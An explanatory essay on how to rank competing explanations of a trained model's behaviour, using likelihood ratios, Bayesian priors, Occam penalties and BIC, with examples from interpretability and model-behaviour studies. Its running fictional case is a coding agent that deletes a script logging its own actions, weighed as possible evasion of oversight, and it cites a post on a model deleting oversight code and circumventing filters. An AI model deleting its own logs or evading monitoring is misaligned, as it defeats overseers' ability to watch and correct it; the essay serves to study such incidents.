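# How to rank explanations of a trained model's behaviour when no test separates them

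## Competing explanations and the ways a test can be missing

A post-hoc explanation of a trained model's behaviour is an account, given after the fact, of why the model behaved as it did. People need such accounts because nobody writes a neural network's behaviour by hand. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs score well, leaving developers with a working system but no design document. When the system does something odd or harmful, they examine whatever evidence they have (a transcript, the weights, the training data) and propose a reason. Often several reasons fit all the evidence, and nobody can run a test that distinguishes them.

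In writing on explainable AI, "post-hoc explanation" often has a narrower meaning. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) contrasts models that people can interpret by design with post-hoc methods, which fit a second, readable function to approximate a finished model. The broader sense also includes explanations in ordinary words, such as "it misread the instruction", which are usually harder to test.

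### What an explanation can be about

"Why did the model do that?" can be a request for the computation, meaning the steps inside the network that turned this input into this output. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, use the example of a cash register. Anyone can see that it does addition, but the total on the receipt doesn't show whether it adds in decimal, binary or Roman numerals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a similar distinction for networks. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it yields the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's internal activations, layer by layer. Researchers often describe the computation as a circuit, a part of the network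 that they claim carries out the behaviour.

The same question can also be about motive or disposition, meaning what the model wanted and what it believed. One objection is that a network may contain nothing that deserves to be called a motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, avoids this objection by defining motivations as simple, easily described factors that help explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. Even under this definition, motives are hard to identify. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad, in which an observer who knows what an animal wants can infer from its actions what it believes. With a language model, the observer often has only the action and must guess both the belief and the desire.

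The question can also be what in the training data or rewards produced the habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces why the company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. One candidate explanation was that the models had picked up a broad internet trend, in which case the creatures should have appeared fairly evenly across ChatGPT's answers. But a personality setting called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The reward signal meant to encourage that personality scored outputs with creature words above outputs without them in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. This is good evidence about where the habit came from, but it doesn't show which part of the network produces the goblin mentions. Studying how mechanisms form is a separate field from describing them, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory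 of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability research has mostly described what networks learned, with much less work on how and why those mechanisms form.

Explanations of different kinds do not compete. A reward may have instilled a disposition that a circuit now carries out, and then explanations that cite the reward, the disposition or the circuit are all true. Likewise, an agent may have deleted a file both because training rewarded fast builds and because it took the file for dead code. Evidence for one of these explanations is not evidence against the other, so ranking makes sense only among explanations that answer the same question.

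### The archived incident

In a fictional case, a company asks a coding agent, a model that can edit files and run commands, to speed up a software build. The agent deletes a script that logs the agent's actions. By the time anyone asks why, the developer has retired the model, and only the transcript survives. It shows that the agent deleted the script, left other unused files alone, and mentioned the deletion in its closing summary.

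There are three candidate explanations. Under confusion, the agent took the script for dead code. Under zeal, it knew the script was wanted but put speed first. Under evasion, it did not want to be logged. These explanations compete because all three concern the agent's unobserved beliefs and motives. Confusion and evasion differ on both, since confusion combines a false belief about the script with an ordinary wish to do the job, while evasion combines a true belief with a wish that nobody gave the agent. Zeal shares its belief with evasion and its motive with confusion.

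It matters a good deal which explanation is right. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* opens with a very similar case, in which a model deletes oversight code. It points out that if the model was merely confused, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. A model that was deliberately subverting oversight would find a way around the filter, and its developer would need far more expensive protection. Researchers who investigate real incidents of this sort, as in *Why did my model do that*, usually still have the model to experiment on, but nobody has the model from the archived incident.

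### Three senses of "untestable"

People call explanations untestable for reasons that have little in common, and each calls for a different response.

Sometimes a test is possible in principle but its materials are lost or closed to investigators, as with an archived incident. With the weights and a copy of the files, an investigator could rerun the task many times with small changes. If the cause was confusion, deletions should become rarer when the script is clearly labelled as in use. If it was zeal, they should become rarer when deleting the script no longer saves time. If it was evasion, they should become rarer when the script logs something other than the agent. Nobody can now carry out these runs, and all three explanations fit the one run on record. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different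 behaviour in deployment, depending on the motive behind it. An equal fit to the record is therefore only weak evidence that the explanations are equivalent.

Better record-keeping is part of the answer to lost materials. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, replicating an incident requires at least the full message history and snapshots of the file system, and even these may not be enough if the model was interacting with live outside services. The post suggests that language models might simulate the missing replies. *From personas to intentions* names two further kinds of evidence for separating motives that produce the same behaviour, the model's internals and the results of interventions, but neither can be obtained once the weights are gone. If the weights exist but a company keeps them closed, an investigator can reasonably ask for access or ask the company to run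 the test. If the missing materials can't be recovered, an investigator can only work with the surviving evidence, say which test would have settled the matter, and treat any ranking as tentative.

A second reason is that the explanations may be observationally equivalent, meaning that they assign the same probability to every possible observation. Suppose one investigator says the agent valued speed highly and the log moderately, and another says it valued speed moderately and the log only slightly. If everything the agent does and computes depends only on the ratio of the two values, no rerun will separate these accounts, and neither will recovering the weights. For attributions of belief, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* goes further and allows that there may be no ground truth about which of several attributions is correct.

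When no possible test separates the explanations, the reasonable response is to stop trying to choose one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends reporting the whole set of equally good explanations instead of an arbitrary one. But claims of equivalence deserve some suspicion, because many hold only for one kind of observation. Two explanations that predict all the same outputs may predict different results when a researcher switches off part of the network. The paper distinguishes two reasons why many explanations can fit. In underspecification, the method allows too many candidates, and the remedy is to restrict them. In overdetermination, the network itself contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour, and the remedy is to ask richer questions, typically through more targeted interventions. Neither remedy can test between strictly equivalent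 explanations, because restricting the candidates only means deciding to exclude one, and no intervention separates them.

The third reason a test can be missing is that the explanation is too vague to predict anything. "The agent was misaligned" fits an agent that deletes the script and one that keeps it, an agent that reports the deletion and one that hides it. No archive or new instrument will help until whoever proposed the explanation derives a prediction from it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this for claims about components of a network. If switching off a component changes the behaviour, the component matters, but the same effect can fit different accounts of what it does. The researcher should therefore state the operation the component supposedly performs and derive where and when an effect should appear,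 which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same.

Explanations based on motive can also be made more precise. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* counts a bad action as misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead, and as a mistake if it caused harm without realising. This standard separates confusion, which is a mistake, from zeal and evasion, but it doesn't separate zeal from evasion because both are misalignment.

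Two explanations are tied when they give the evidence the same probability. A vague explanation may give it no particular probability, which is easy to mistake for a tie. Treating it as one gives the vague explanation the same credit as explanations that made a prediction.

### Likelihoods, priors and what happens in a tie

Defining a tie more exactly requires a few terms from probability. The likelihood of the evidence under an explanation is the probability of that evidence if the explanation is true, not the probability that the explanation is true, as "likelihood" often means in everyday English. For example, an agent that did not want to be logged would quite probably delete the logger, so the deletion has a high likelihood under evasion. But agents may delete loggers far more often for mundane reasons, so a high likelihood doesn't imply that an agent which deletes a logger probably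 wanted to evade logging.

The probability of an explanation before the evidence comes in is its prior, and its probability afterwards is its posterior. Write A and B for two explanations, E for the evidence, and P(E | A) for the probability of E if A is true. Bayes' rule gives the posterior of A:

P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E)

The same holds for B. Dividing the equation for A by the one for B removes P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, and leaves the rule in its odds form:

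P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. The odds form is convenient because it leaves out P(E), the probability of the evidence. P(E) is usually the hardest term to obtain, since it depends on every possible explanation of the evidence, including those nobody has thought of. But the odds only compare two explanations, so A may be far more probable than B while both are improbable.

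Now suppose that A and B give all the evidence the same probability, and that this probability is not zero. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = P(A) / P(B)

When the evidence is equally probable under explanations A and B, it does not change the odds between them, whether that probability is high or low. More evidence of the same sort does not help, because each further item multiplies the odds by 1. The evidence can still make both A and B more credible relative to a third explanation under which it was less probable.

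The condition covers the evidence as a whole. Two explanations can differ on every item and still tie overall, if the items that favour one offset the items that favour the other. In the archived incident, the unused files that the agent left untouched seem to count against confusion, since an agent clearing out dead code might have been expected to remove them too. The mention in the summary seems to count against evasion. Whether these balance out depends on how strongly each counts against its explanation.

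A question about a model is identifiable when the obtainable data allow only one answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a formal version for explanations of computation. The researcher fixes a range of questions to ask of the network, a class of admissible explanations, and a measure of error. Each explanation e then has an expected error

L(e) = the average, over the questions q, of the error between the network's true answer to q and the answer that e gives

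and the task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest L (setting aside differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore). Identifiability therefore depends on which questions one can ask as well as on the network. If some explanation answers every question perfectly, taking questions away can never reduce the number of perfect explanations and may increase it. Retiring a model takes away nearly all of them. Why the agent deleted the script may well have been an identifiable question while the weights existed, and may have stopped being one on the day the developer erased them.

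The paper also states that when a task is not identifiable, a Bayesian's posterior should stay spread out over the set of equally good explanations. This holds only if the prior was spread out. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, evidence that fits two explanations equally well leaves their relative odds unchanged. An investigator who starts out nearly sure of evasion, and whose evidence fits zeal just as well, will therefore still favour evasion over zeal by the same odds. The investigator may mistake this preference for a finding, although it came from the prior and not from the transcript.

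### Five views and three questions

When evidence does little or nothing to separate explanations, people do one of five things. Some only compare likelihoods, reporting which explanation the evidence favours and how strongly. Bayesians add priors and compute posteriors. Others prefer the explanation with more explanatory virtues, such as simplicity or scope, which they take as signs of truth. Critics of just-so stories decline to rank at all. A just-so story is an explanation that people accept because it fits what is already known, though it was never put to a test it could have failed. Pluralists hold that several explanations can be equally correct.

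These views differ on three questions. The first is whether evidence has a definite probability under an explanation given in words, such as "it did not want to be logged". If it doesn't, there is no likelihood ratio to compute. The second is whether simplicity is a guide to truth about trained networks, which matters most when the likelihoods are equal and the ranking depends only on the prior. The third is whether the true explanation is among those considered, since a comparison of confusion, zeal and evasion will rank one of them first even if the agent deleted the script for some other reason.

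## Ranking by likelihood ratio

Likelihoodists compare explanations by the likelihood ratio alone. They leave out the prior odds, and so they don't say how probable any explanation is.

### The law of likelihood

This view rests on the law of likelihood, which the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed in 1965. Under the law, evidence E favours explanation A over explanation B if P(E | A) is greater than P(E | B). Most likelihoodists, including the statistician Richard Royall, add that the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly E favours A over B.

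Hacking (1972), reviewing a book on likelihood by the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards, illustrates the idea with an example from Daniel Bernoulli. Either a novice or a master has been shooting at a target, and the arrows cluster around the bull's-eye. The cluster would be very unlikely if the novice was shooting and much less surprising if the master was, so it favours the master. This argument doesn't require knowing how often each man shoots. If we knew that the two had tossed a coin for the bow, we could also calculate the probability that the master was shooting, but without some fact of that kind we can only say which explanation the cluster favours.

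Edwards was content to stop there. He said that he had no degrees of belief in the genetic hypotheses he studied and that nobody was forcing him to bet on them. He also rejected the standard statistical tests, which are justified by their low error rates over many repetitions, because he wanted to know how one body of evidence bore on his hypotheses. An investigator with a single transcript from a retired model wants to know much the same thing.

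Likelihoodists also claim that likelihoods are more objective than priors. *Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism* cites the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argues that Darwin applied the law of likelihood in his case for common ancestry, and that Eddington applied it when he used the bending of starlight during an eclipse to support Einstein. But the paper adds that people don't always agree on likelihoods, and that they do agree on some priors because those rest on historical data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, likelihoodists compare explanations only where the likelihoods are completely objective. A strict likelihoodist would therefore not compare many explanations given in words, since people may well disagree about how often an agent that "did not want to be logged" would delete a logger.

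Royall distinguished three questions: what the evidence shows, what to believe, and what to do. The law of likelihood answers only the first. A developer who learns that a transcript favours evasion over confusion still doesn't know whether evasion is probable or whether to guard against it.

### How much a ratio is worth

During the Second World War, Alan Turing and his fellow codebreakers had to combine many small clues about German naval messages. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, describes the measure they used, which he later called the weight of evidence. For a comparison of A with B it is the logarithm of the ratio:

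W = log [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the weights of separate items of evidence can be added. Turing's unit was the deciban, and a weight in decibans is 10 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A ratio of 10 is 10 decibans, a ratio of 2 is about 3, and a ratio of 1 is zero. Good thought that one deciban, a ratio of about 5 to 4, was roughly the smallest weight that human judgement could perceive. He was a Bayesian and took the logarithm of the factor by which evidence multiplies the odds. This factor equals a plain likelihood ratio only when each hypothesis gives the evidence a definite probability. Edwards used the same logarithm, to a different base, without the Bayesian interpretation.

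Royall used two urns to illustrate how strong a likelihood ratio is. One holds only white balls, and the other is half white and half black. Someone draws from one of them, returning the ball each time. Each white ball favours the all-white urn by a factor of 2, so three in a row give a ratio of 8 and five in a row give 32. Royall proposed these as benchmarks, calling 8 (about 9 decibans) fairly strong evidence and 32 (about 15 decibans) strong evidence.

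The benchmarks are useful only if a ratio of 8 means the same strength of evidence in every application, and Hacking came to doubt that it does. Suppose an army captures an enemy tank with the serial number 2176, and the enemy numbers its tanks from 1. If the enemy built N tanks, the chance of capturing this one is 1/N, so the capture favours a total of 2176 over a total of 3000 by about 1.4. A suitable measurement could give the same ratio for two hypotheses about the width of a grating. Hacking saw no reason to call the evidence equally strong in both cases. Edwards answered that people learn what such numbers mean by using them, as a visitor to France learns what 30 degrees Celsius feels like. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) accepts Hacking's objection but argues that the ratio can be calibrated to mean the same across applications. Nobody has much of the experience that Edwards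 relied on when it comes to post-hoc explanations, because investigators rarely find out which explanation was right.

Royall also stressed a limit on how often evidence misleads. If B is true, the probability of getting evidence that favours A over B by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k. This follows from a result that Good credits to Turing, that the average factor in favour of a wrong hypothesis is 1. Good's example is a die that may be fair or may be loaded to show a six one third of the time. A six favours loading by a factor of 2, and any other number gives a factor of 4/5, which counts slightly against loading. If the die is fair, the average factor in favour of loading is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1. The factor is never negative, so if it reached k more than 1/k of the time, those cases alone would push the average above 1. Evidence for the wrong hypothesis therefore reaches Royall's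 benchmark of 8 at most 12.5% of the time, and 32 at most about 3% of the time.

The 1/k bound holds only if both hypotheses give every possible outcome a definite probability and the investigator fixed both before seeing the evidence. It protects against favouring A when B is true, but not when both are false. The probability that the evidence in hand is misleading depends on the priors, so 1/k is not that probability.

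Weaker misleading evidence is much more common. *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence* (Good, 2003) describes another of Turing's results, which applies when weights of evidence follow a normal distribution. Their standard deviation in decibans is then about three times the square root of their expected value. If an investigator can expect 7 decibans in favour of the truth, the standard deviation is about 8, and the evidence will favour the wrong explanation almost one time in five.

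### The archived incident in numbers

Suppose an investigator assigns the following likelihoods to the three facts in the transcript. The figures are invented, and how to obtain real ones is a separate problem.

| Fact | Confusion | Zeal | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted the logging script | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Left other unused files alone | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Mentioned the deletion | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
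| All three (product) | 0.008 | 0.036 | 0.040 |

The transcript favours evasion over confusion by a factor of 0.040/0.008 = 5, zeal over confusion by 4.5, and evasion over zeal by 0.040/0.036, or about 1.1. None of these ratios reaches Royall's lower benchmark. The evidence for evasion over confusion amounts to 7 decibans. For evasion over zeal it is less than half a deciban, which on Good's estimate is too little for human judgement to notice. An investigator could reasonably report that the transcript is moderate evidence against confusion and barely separates zeal from evasion.

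The difference between zeal and evasion is small because two large differences nearly cancel. The deletion favours evasion by 7.0 decibans and the untouched files add 1.2, but the mention in the summary favours zeal by 7.8. Small changes to any of these figures could reverse the order.

Multiplying down each column also assumes that the three facts are independent given each explanation. If the agent is evasive, for example, learning that it deleted the script must not change the probability that it left the other files alone or mentioned the deletion. When facts are not independent, the weight of two together is the weight of the first plus the weight of the second given the first, as Good explains. The 0.10 for mentioning the deletion should then be the probability that an evasive agent mentions it given that it deleted the script and left the other files alone.

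That figure could arguably be lower or higher. An agent that deletes a log to avoid being watched has a strong reason to keep quiet about it, so the figure might be 0.05. Evasion's product then falls to 0.020, and the transcript favours zeal over evasion by a factor of 1.8. But an agent that deletes the whole script, when it could have quietly redirected the output, may not care much about concealment, so the figure might instead be 0.20. Evasion's product then rises to 0.080, and the transcript favours evasion over zeal by a factor of 2.2.

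Counting one fact twice is an extreme case of the same mistake. Suppose the transcript shows the deletion both as a command and as a missing entry in a later file listing. Once the investigator has counted the command, the missing entry adds no further evidence. Treating it as independent would multiply the ratio of evasion to zeal by another factor of 5, from 1.1 to 5.6.

Royall's bound gives little reassurance here, because the investigator thought of all three explanations after reading the transcript. Even if the explanations and figures had been ready in advance, the bound would cover every run by a confused agent, including the great majority in which the agent leaves the script alone and nobody investigates. Among confused agents that do delete the script, the table implies that 36% would leave a transcript favouring evasion by 5 or more. That 36% consists of 16% that spare the other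 files and mention the deletion, 4% that spare them and stay silent, and 16% that remove them and stay silent. The bound of 20% holds across all runs, but the error rate among incidents that reach an investigator can exceed it.

### Gremlins and tailored explanations

A hypothesis can have a high likelihood and still be improbable. Pigliucci (2008), in *Probability of gremlins*, quotes Sober's best-known example of this, from the book *Evidence and Evolution*. You hear a noise in the attic and consider the hypothesis that gremlins are bowling up there. The hypothesis has a high likelihood because bowling gremlins would probably make noise, but the noise doesn't make it probable that there are gremlins in the attic.

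The example fails as an objection to likelihoodism, since Sober himself uses it to separate likelihood from probability. The noise does favour bowling gremlins over an empty, silent attic. Likelihoodists accept this but deny that it gives anyone a reason to believe in gremlins. Edwards also offered a way for people to include their background knowledge. They imagine an experiment that would have left them as sceptical of gremlins as they already are, and add its weight, which he called prior support, to the weight of the real evidence. Hacking thought this looked like adding pints of milk to pounds of apples, because prior support measures a person's attitude while ordinary support measures what the data show. His complaint seems right, and if prior support serves the same purpose as a prior, it needs the same defence.

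A tailored explanation is harder to dismiss, because someone can always construct one. Suppose a colleague suggests that the agent had a fixed aim of deleting this script, leaving the other unused files alone and mentioning the deletion. The three facts have probability 1 under this explanation. Its likelihood ratio is 25 against evasion, 28 against zeal and 125 against confusion, all well above Royall's benchmark of 8.

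Royall discussed a similar case, in which someone shuffles what looks like an ordinary pack of cards and the top card is the ace of diamonds. The hypothesis that all 52 cards are aces of diamonds gives this result probability 1, and the hypothesis of an ordinary pack gives it 1/52. Royall accepted that the card favours the trick pack by a factor of 52. But hardly anyone would have thought this trick pack likely before seeing the card, and it may still be very improbable afterwards. Likelihoodists can say the same of the colleague's suggestion.

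They can also point out that the bound on misleading evidence doesn't cover an explanation chosen after seeing the data. Whichever card turns up, the hypothesis that the pack consists entirely of that card beats the hypothesis of an ordinary pack by a likelihood ratio of 52. Similarly, three yes-or-no facts can combine in eight ways, and an explanation can be tailored to each combination. A colleague who chooses among the eight after reading the transcript will always find one that fits perfectly.

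These replies are consistent, but an investigator who ranks by likelihood alone must still rank the colleague's explanation first. Ordinary statistics has milder versions of this problem. In Hacking's tank example, the total with the highest likelihood is exactly 2176, the number on the captured tank. For a single measurement with normally distributed error, the best-supported hypothesis is that the error is zero, a conclusion Hacking called monstrous. To exclude such hypotheses, the investigator needs something other than likelihood, such as a prior or a rule that explanations must come before the evidence.

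### Combining and splitting explanations

A company may care less about whether the explanation is confusion, zeal or evasion than about whether the agent was only trying to do its job, which it was under both confusion and zeal. But "confusion or zeal" is a composite explanation, so it has no single likelihood. The transcript has a probability of 0.008 under confusion and 0.036 under zeal, so its probability under the composite lies between the two, depending on how probable each explanation is if one of them is true. The likelihood ratio favouring evasion over "confusion or zeal" could therefore be anywhere from 1.1 to 5. Choosing a figure in that range requires averaging the two likelihoods with prior probabilities as weights, which likelihoodists want to avoid.

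Edwards replied that a disjunction of hypotheses is not a hypothesis, since no scientist proposes that a crystal has "one or the other" of two refractive indices. Hacking objected that scientists do propose composite hypotheses, for instance that a quantity follows some distribution in a certain family, no matter which. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) makes the related complaint that confining the law to hypotheses that give definite probabilities already narrows it. This restriction is severe for explanations in words. "It did not want to be logged" covers both a mild dislike and an intense one, so evasion is a composite hypothesis, and its column in the table already depends on a judgement about how common each version is.

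Likelihoodists can still report the range of likelihood ratios, which is sometimes narrow enough to be useful. The explanation that the agent knew the script was wanted covers both zeal and evasion, whose likelihoods are 0.036 and 0.040. Its likelihood ratio over confusion is between 4.5 and 5, however one divides the probability between zeal and evasion.

Splitting an explanation leads to ties. If one version says the agent disliked logs for their own sake, another says it avoided them as a means to some further end, and both keep evasion's figures in the table, then both have likelihood 0.040 and their ratio is 1. Pacer, Williams and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments*, discuss a similar tie in an electrical circuit, where current gets through if gate A fails, or if gate B fails together with C or D. Each of these combinations gives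 the current probability 1, so likelihood can't be used to rank them. One model tested in the paper divides each explanation's likelihood by the sum of its rivals' likelihoods. As given there, it can't break ties either, because explanations with equal likelihoods also have equal sums for their rivals. The model matched people's choices of the best explanation better than a model that picks the most probable one, but this is evidence about what people find explanatory, not about which explanations are true.

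For a likelihoodist, a ratio of 1 is the correct report. A run in which being logged would not have interfered with any further goal might separate the two versions, but the archive contains none.

A list ordered by likelihood can mislead a reader who takes it for a list ordered by probability. If someone splits evasion into ten versions that all fit the transcript equally well, each keeps the likelihood of 0.040 and ranks above zeal, but the split makes neither evasion nor any of its versions more probable.

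## Ranking by Bayesian posterior probability

A company deciding what to believe about an incident needs posterior probabilities, which require priors as well as likelihoods. Bayesians have to defend those priors, which for a retired model may be based on little more than experience with similar systems.

### Posteriors for the archived incident

Suppose that before reading the transcript, the investigator gives confusion a prior of 0.60, zeal 0.35 and evasion 0.05. These figures are as invented as the likelihoods. They suit someone who thinks that agents often misread code, quite often cut corners and rarely try to avoid logging. Multiplying each prior by the likelihood of the whole transcript gives:

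- Confusion: 0.60 × 0.008 = 0.0048
- Zeal: 0.35 × 0.036 = 0.0126
- Evasion: 0.05 × 0.040 = 0.0020

The products add up to 0.0194, which is the overall probability of the transcript if no fourth explanation is possible. Dividing each product by 0.0194 gives posteriors of about 0.25, 0.65 and 0.10. Zeal now ranks first, although evasion had the highest likelihood. Taking the facts one at a time shows how the probabilities move:

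| | Confusion | Zeal | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transcript | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| After the deletion | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| After the untouched files | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| After the mention in the summary | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

Had the agent's closing summary been lost, zeal and evasion would be almost level.

The transcript is only 1.1 times as probable under evasion as under zeal, so evasion overtakes zeal only if the ratio of its prior probability to zeal's exceeds 0.036/0.040, or 0.9. The investigator's ratio is 0.05/0.35, or about 0.14. To rank evasion first, someone would have to think it nearly as probable as zeal before reading the transcript.

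This order is also less fragile than the order by likelihood. If the probability that an evasive agent mentions the deletion is 0.05 or 0.20 instead of 0.10, the threshold changes from 0.9 to 1.8 or 0.45, but zeal still ranks first in both cases.

Priors also make it possible to combine explanations. "Confusion or zeal" has a posterior of 0.90, and its likelihood is the average of the two explanations' likelihoods, weighted by their priors, which is about 0.018. The transcript therefore favours evasion over "confusion or zeal" by a factor of 2.2. Without priors, a likelihoodist could say only that the factor lies between 1.1 and 5. If someone splits evasion into ten equally probable versions, the versions share its prior, each has a posterior of about 0.01, and none ranks above zeal.

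Splitting an explanation into versions can still distort a ranked list. Seven equal versions of zeal would have posteriors of about 0.09 each and rank below evasion. *Quantifying Entrainment Evidence* (2026), which compares hypotheses about brain recordings, describes the same dilution, in which four similar hypotheses that all fit well may end up with only 25% each. The paper treats this as a deliberate feature of Bayesian inference. The dilution does no harm if the reader adds up the versions' probabilities. But if an investigator gives every item on the list the same prior, listing more versions of zeal raises its total probability. It is safer to set priors for the broad explanations and divide each prior among that explanation's versions.

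A posterior can also help us decide what to do. Evasion ranks last, with a probability of 0.10, but a precaution that would prevent the harm from an evasive agent is still worth taking if that harm is more than about ten times as bad as the precaution's downsides.

### The penalty for flexibility

Most explanations in words leave details open, so they can often fit whatever happened. To account for this, Bayesians average the likelihood over all the versions of an explanation that its open details allow, weighting each version by how probable it was, given the explanation, before the evidence came in. This average is called the marginal likelihood.

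Suppose a rigid explanation gives some evidence a probability of 0.9. A flexible rival has ten equally likely versions, of which one gives the evidence a probability of 1.0 and the other nine give it 0.05. The marginal likelihood of the flexible explanation is

(1 × 1.0 + 9 × 0.05) / 10 = 0.145

The ratio of marginal likelihoods, called the Bayes factor, is 0.9/0.145, or about 6 to 1 in favour of the rigid explanation, even though the best version of the flexible one fits better. On Harold Jeffreys's scale, a factor of 6 is substantial evidence but not strong.

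The Occam factor is the number by which averaging reduces an explanation's best fit:

marginal likelihood = likelihood of the best version × Occam factor

It is 0.145 for the flexible explanation and 1 for the rigid one. This penalty doesn't depend on believing that simple explanations are more often true, and whether they also deserve a higher prior is a separate question. The number of versions doesn't create a penalty by itself either, since ten versions that all gave the evidence a probability of 0.9 would carry none. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) notes that Bayes factors can be proved to penalise complexity automatically in certain simple cases.

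The penalty depends on how the investigator weights the versions. If the investigator had good reason beforehand to give the best version half the weight, the flexible explanation has an average likelihood of 0.525 and the Bayes factor falls to 1.7. Moving all the weight to the best version after seeing the evidence removes the penalty, which is what the colleague did by proposing a fixed aim that matched all three facts in the transcript. Before the run, such an aim could have matched any of the eight combinations of facts, so with equal weights "the agent had some fixed aim" has a marginal likelihood of 1/8, or 0.125.

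The colleague's explanation still has a likelihood of 0.125, about 3.5 times zeal's 0.036, so the Occam factor alone does not rank it below zeal. That ranking also requires a low prior. If the investigator gives fixed aims of this kind a total prior of 0.01, the product of prior and likelihood is 0.00125, about a tenth of zeal's.

Minimum description length, a method Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, makes the same comparison in bits. It selects the explanation that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. Under an ideal code, something with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to describe. The evidence in the example takes 0.15 bits under the rigid explanation and 2.79 under the flexible one. The difference of 2.63 bits gives the same Bayes factor, since 2 to the power 2.63 is about 6.2. A cruder code uses 3.32 bits to identify the best of the ten versions and no further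 bits for the evidence. Its description is longer than 2.79 bits because it ignores the small probability that the other nine versions assigned to the evidence.

If an explanation's prior sets the number of bits needed to state it, the explanation with the highest posterior always has the shortest total description. In the archived incident, the totals are 6.3 bits for zeal, 7.7 for confusion and 9.0 for evasion. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes standards for explanations of a network's mechanisms, puts the idea informally, saying that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in them. But the length of a statement depends on its language. "It did not want to be logged" is short in English and would be very long as a description of weights, so choosing a language amounts to choosing a prior.

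For explanations with adjustable numbers, called parameters, the averaging is often too hard to do exactly, and researchers commonly use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) instead:

BIC = k × ln n − 2 × ln(likelihood of the best version)

Here k is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. A lower BIC is better, and −BIC/2 approximates the log marginal likelihood. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) uses this approximation to compare models of human choices.

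An extra parameter sometimes improves the fit by more than the BIC penalty for adding it. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) fits two accounts to Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices between gambles and sure payments. The first has one parameter, treats Claude as indifferent to risk, and has a BIC of 2520.9. The second adds a parameter for Claude's attitude to risk. This raises the penalty by about 8 points but improves the fit by about 371, so the BIC falls to 2158.1.

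More data also helps a flexible explanation if that explanation is true. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) analyses sequences in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. The penalty for complexity ranks the simpler account first when it is true. When the more complex account is true, its advantage in fit grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the length, so the complex account eventually ranks first. A single short transcript may well end before that happens.

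### Rival accounts of GPT-5's play

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, scored rival accounts of real models in this way. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 and a DeepSeek model play rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead. Each run lasted 40 rounds against one opponent. The researchers called the moves J, Q and Z because language models tend to favour some of the usual names. They joined the GPT-5 runs in threes, one against each opponent, to make 188 artificial players with 120 choices each.

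They fitted six accounts of how a player chooses. In the simplest, the player repeats moves that have worked before. In the most elaborate, CHASE, which has five parameters, the player keeps updating a belief about how many steps ahead the opponent reasons, and responds to that belief. In ToMk, a related account with three parameters, the player can also simulate an opponent's reasoning but updates their confidence by a rule of thumb.

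For GPT-5, ToMk won with a protected exceedance probability of 1.00. This is the probability that an account is the most common one in a population of players, adjusted for chance differences. CHASE won with 1.00 for human players and for DeepSeek's model under the ordinary prompt. When the researchers told DeepSeek's model to predict the opponent's move before choosing, a two-parameter account won with 0.99. In this account, the player estimates how often the opponent makes each move and responds to that.

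CHASE and ToMk did not differ significantly in raw fit to GPT-5's choices, so the ranking for GPT-5 came almost entirely from the penalty for CHASE's two extra parameters. The size of that penalty depends on the approximation. At equal fit, the odds against CHASE under BIC are 120 to 1 for each player. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) has a milder, fixed penalty per parameter, and converting it to odds in the same way gives about 7 to 1. Sohail and colleagues computed both scores. They then used CHASE to study GPT-5's beliefs from round to round, because none of the other accounts estimates them.

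An account can have a probability of 1.00 here and still be wrong, because the probability only compares the six accounts with each other. In a second game, the model played an employee who chose each round whether to work or shirk. The same researchers ranked accounts of its behaviour by how well they predicted held-out choices, then simulated play from the winners. For DeepSeek's model under the ordinary prompt, the winning account implied that the model would work in 66% of rounds, but it actually worked in 1.4%.

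The most common explanation in a population may also be wrong about some of its members. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) uses BIC to compare explanations of decisions made in pairs. The explanation that agents take the other party into account came first overall, but it was the best one for only 53% of the language model agents, compared with 68% of the humans. For an investigator trying to explain one run from its transcript, such a result would serve better as a prior than as an answer.

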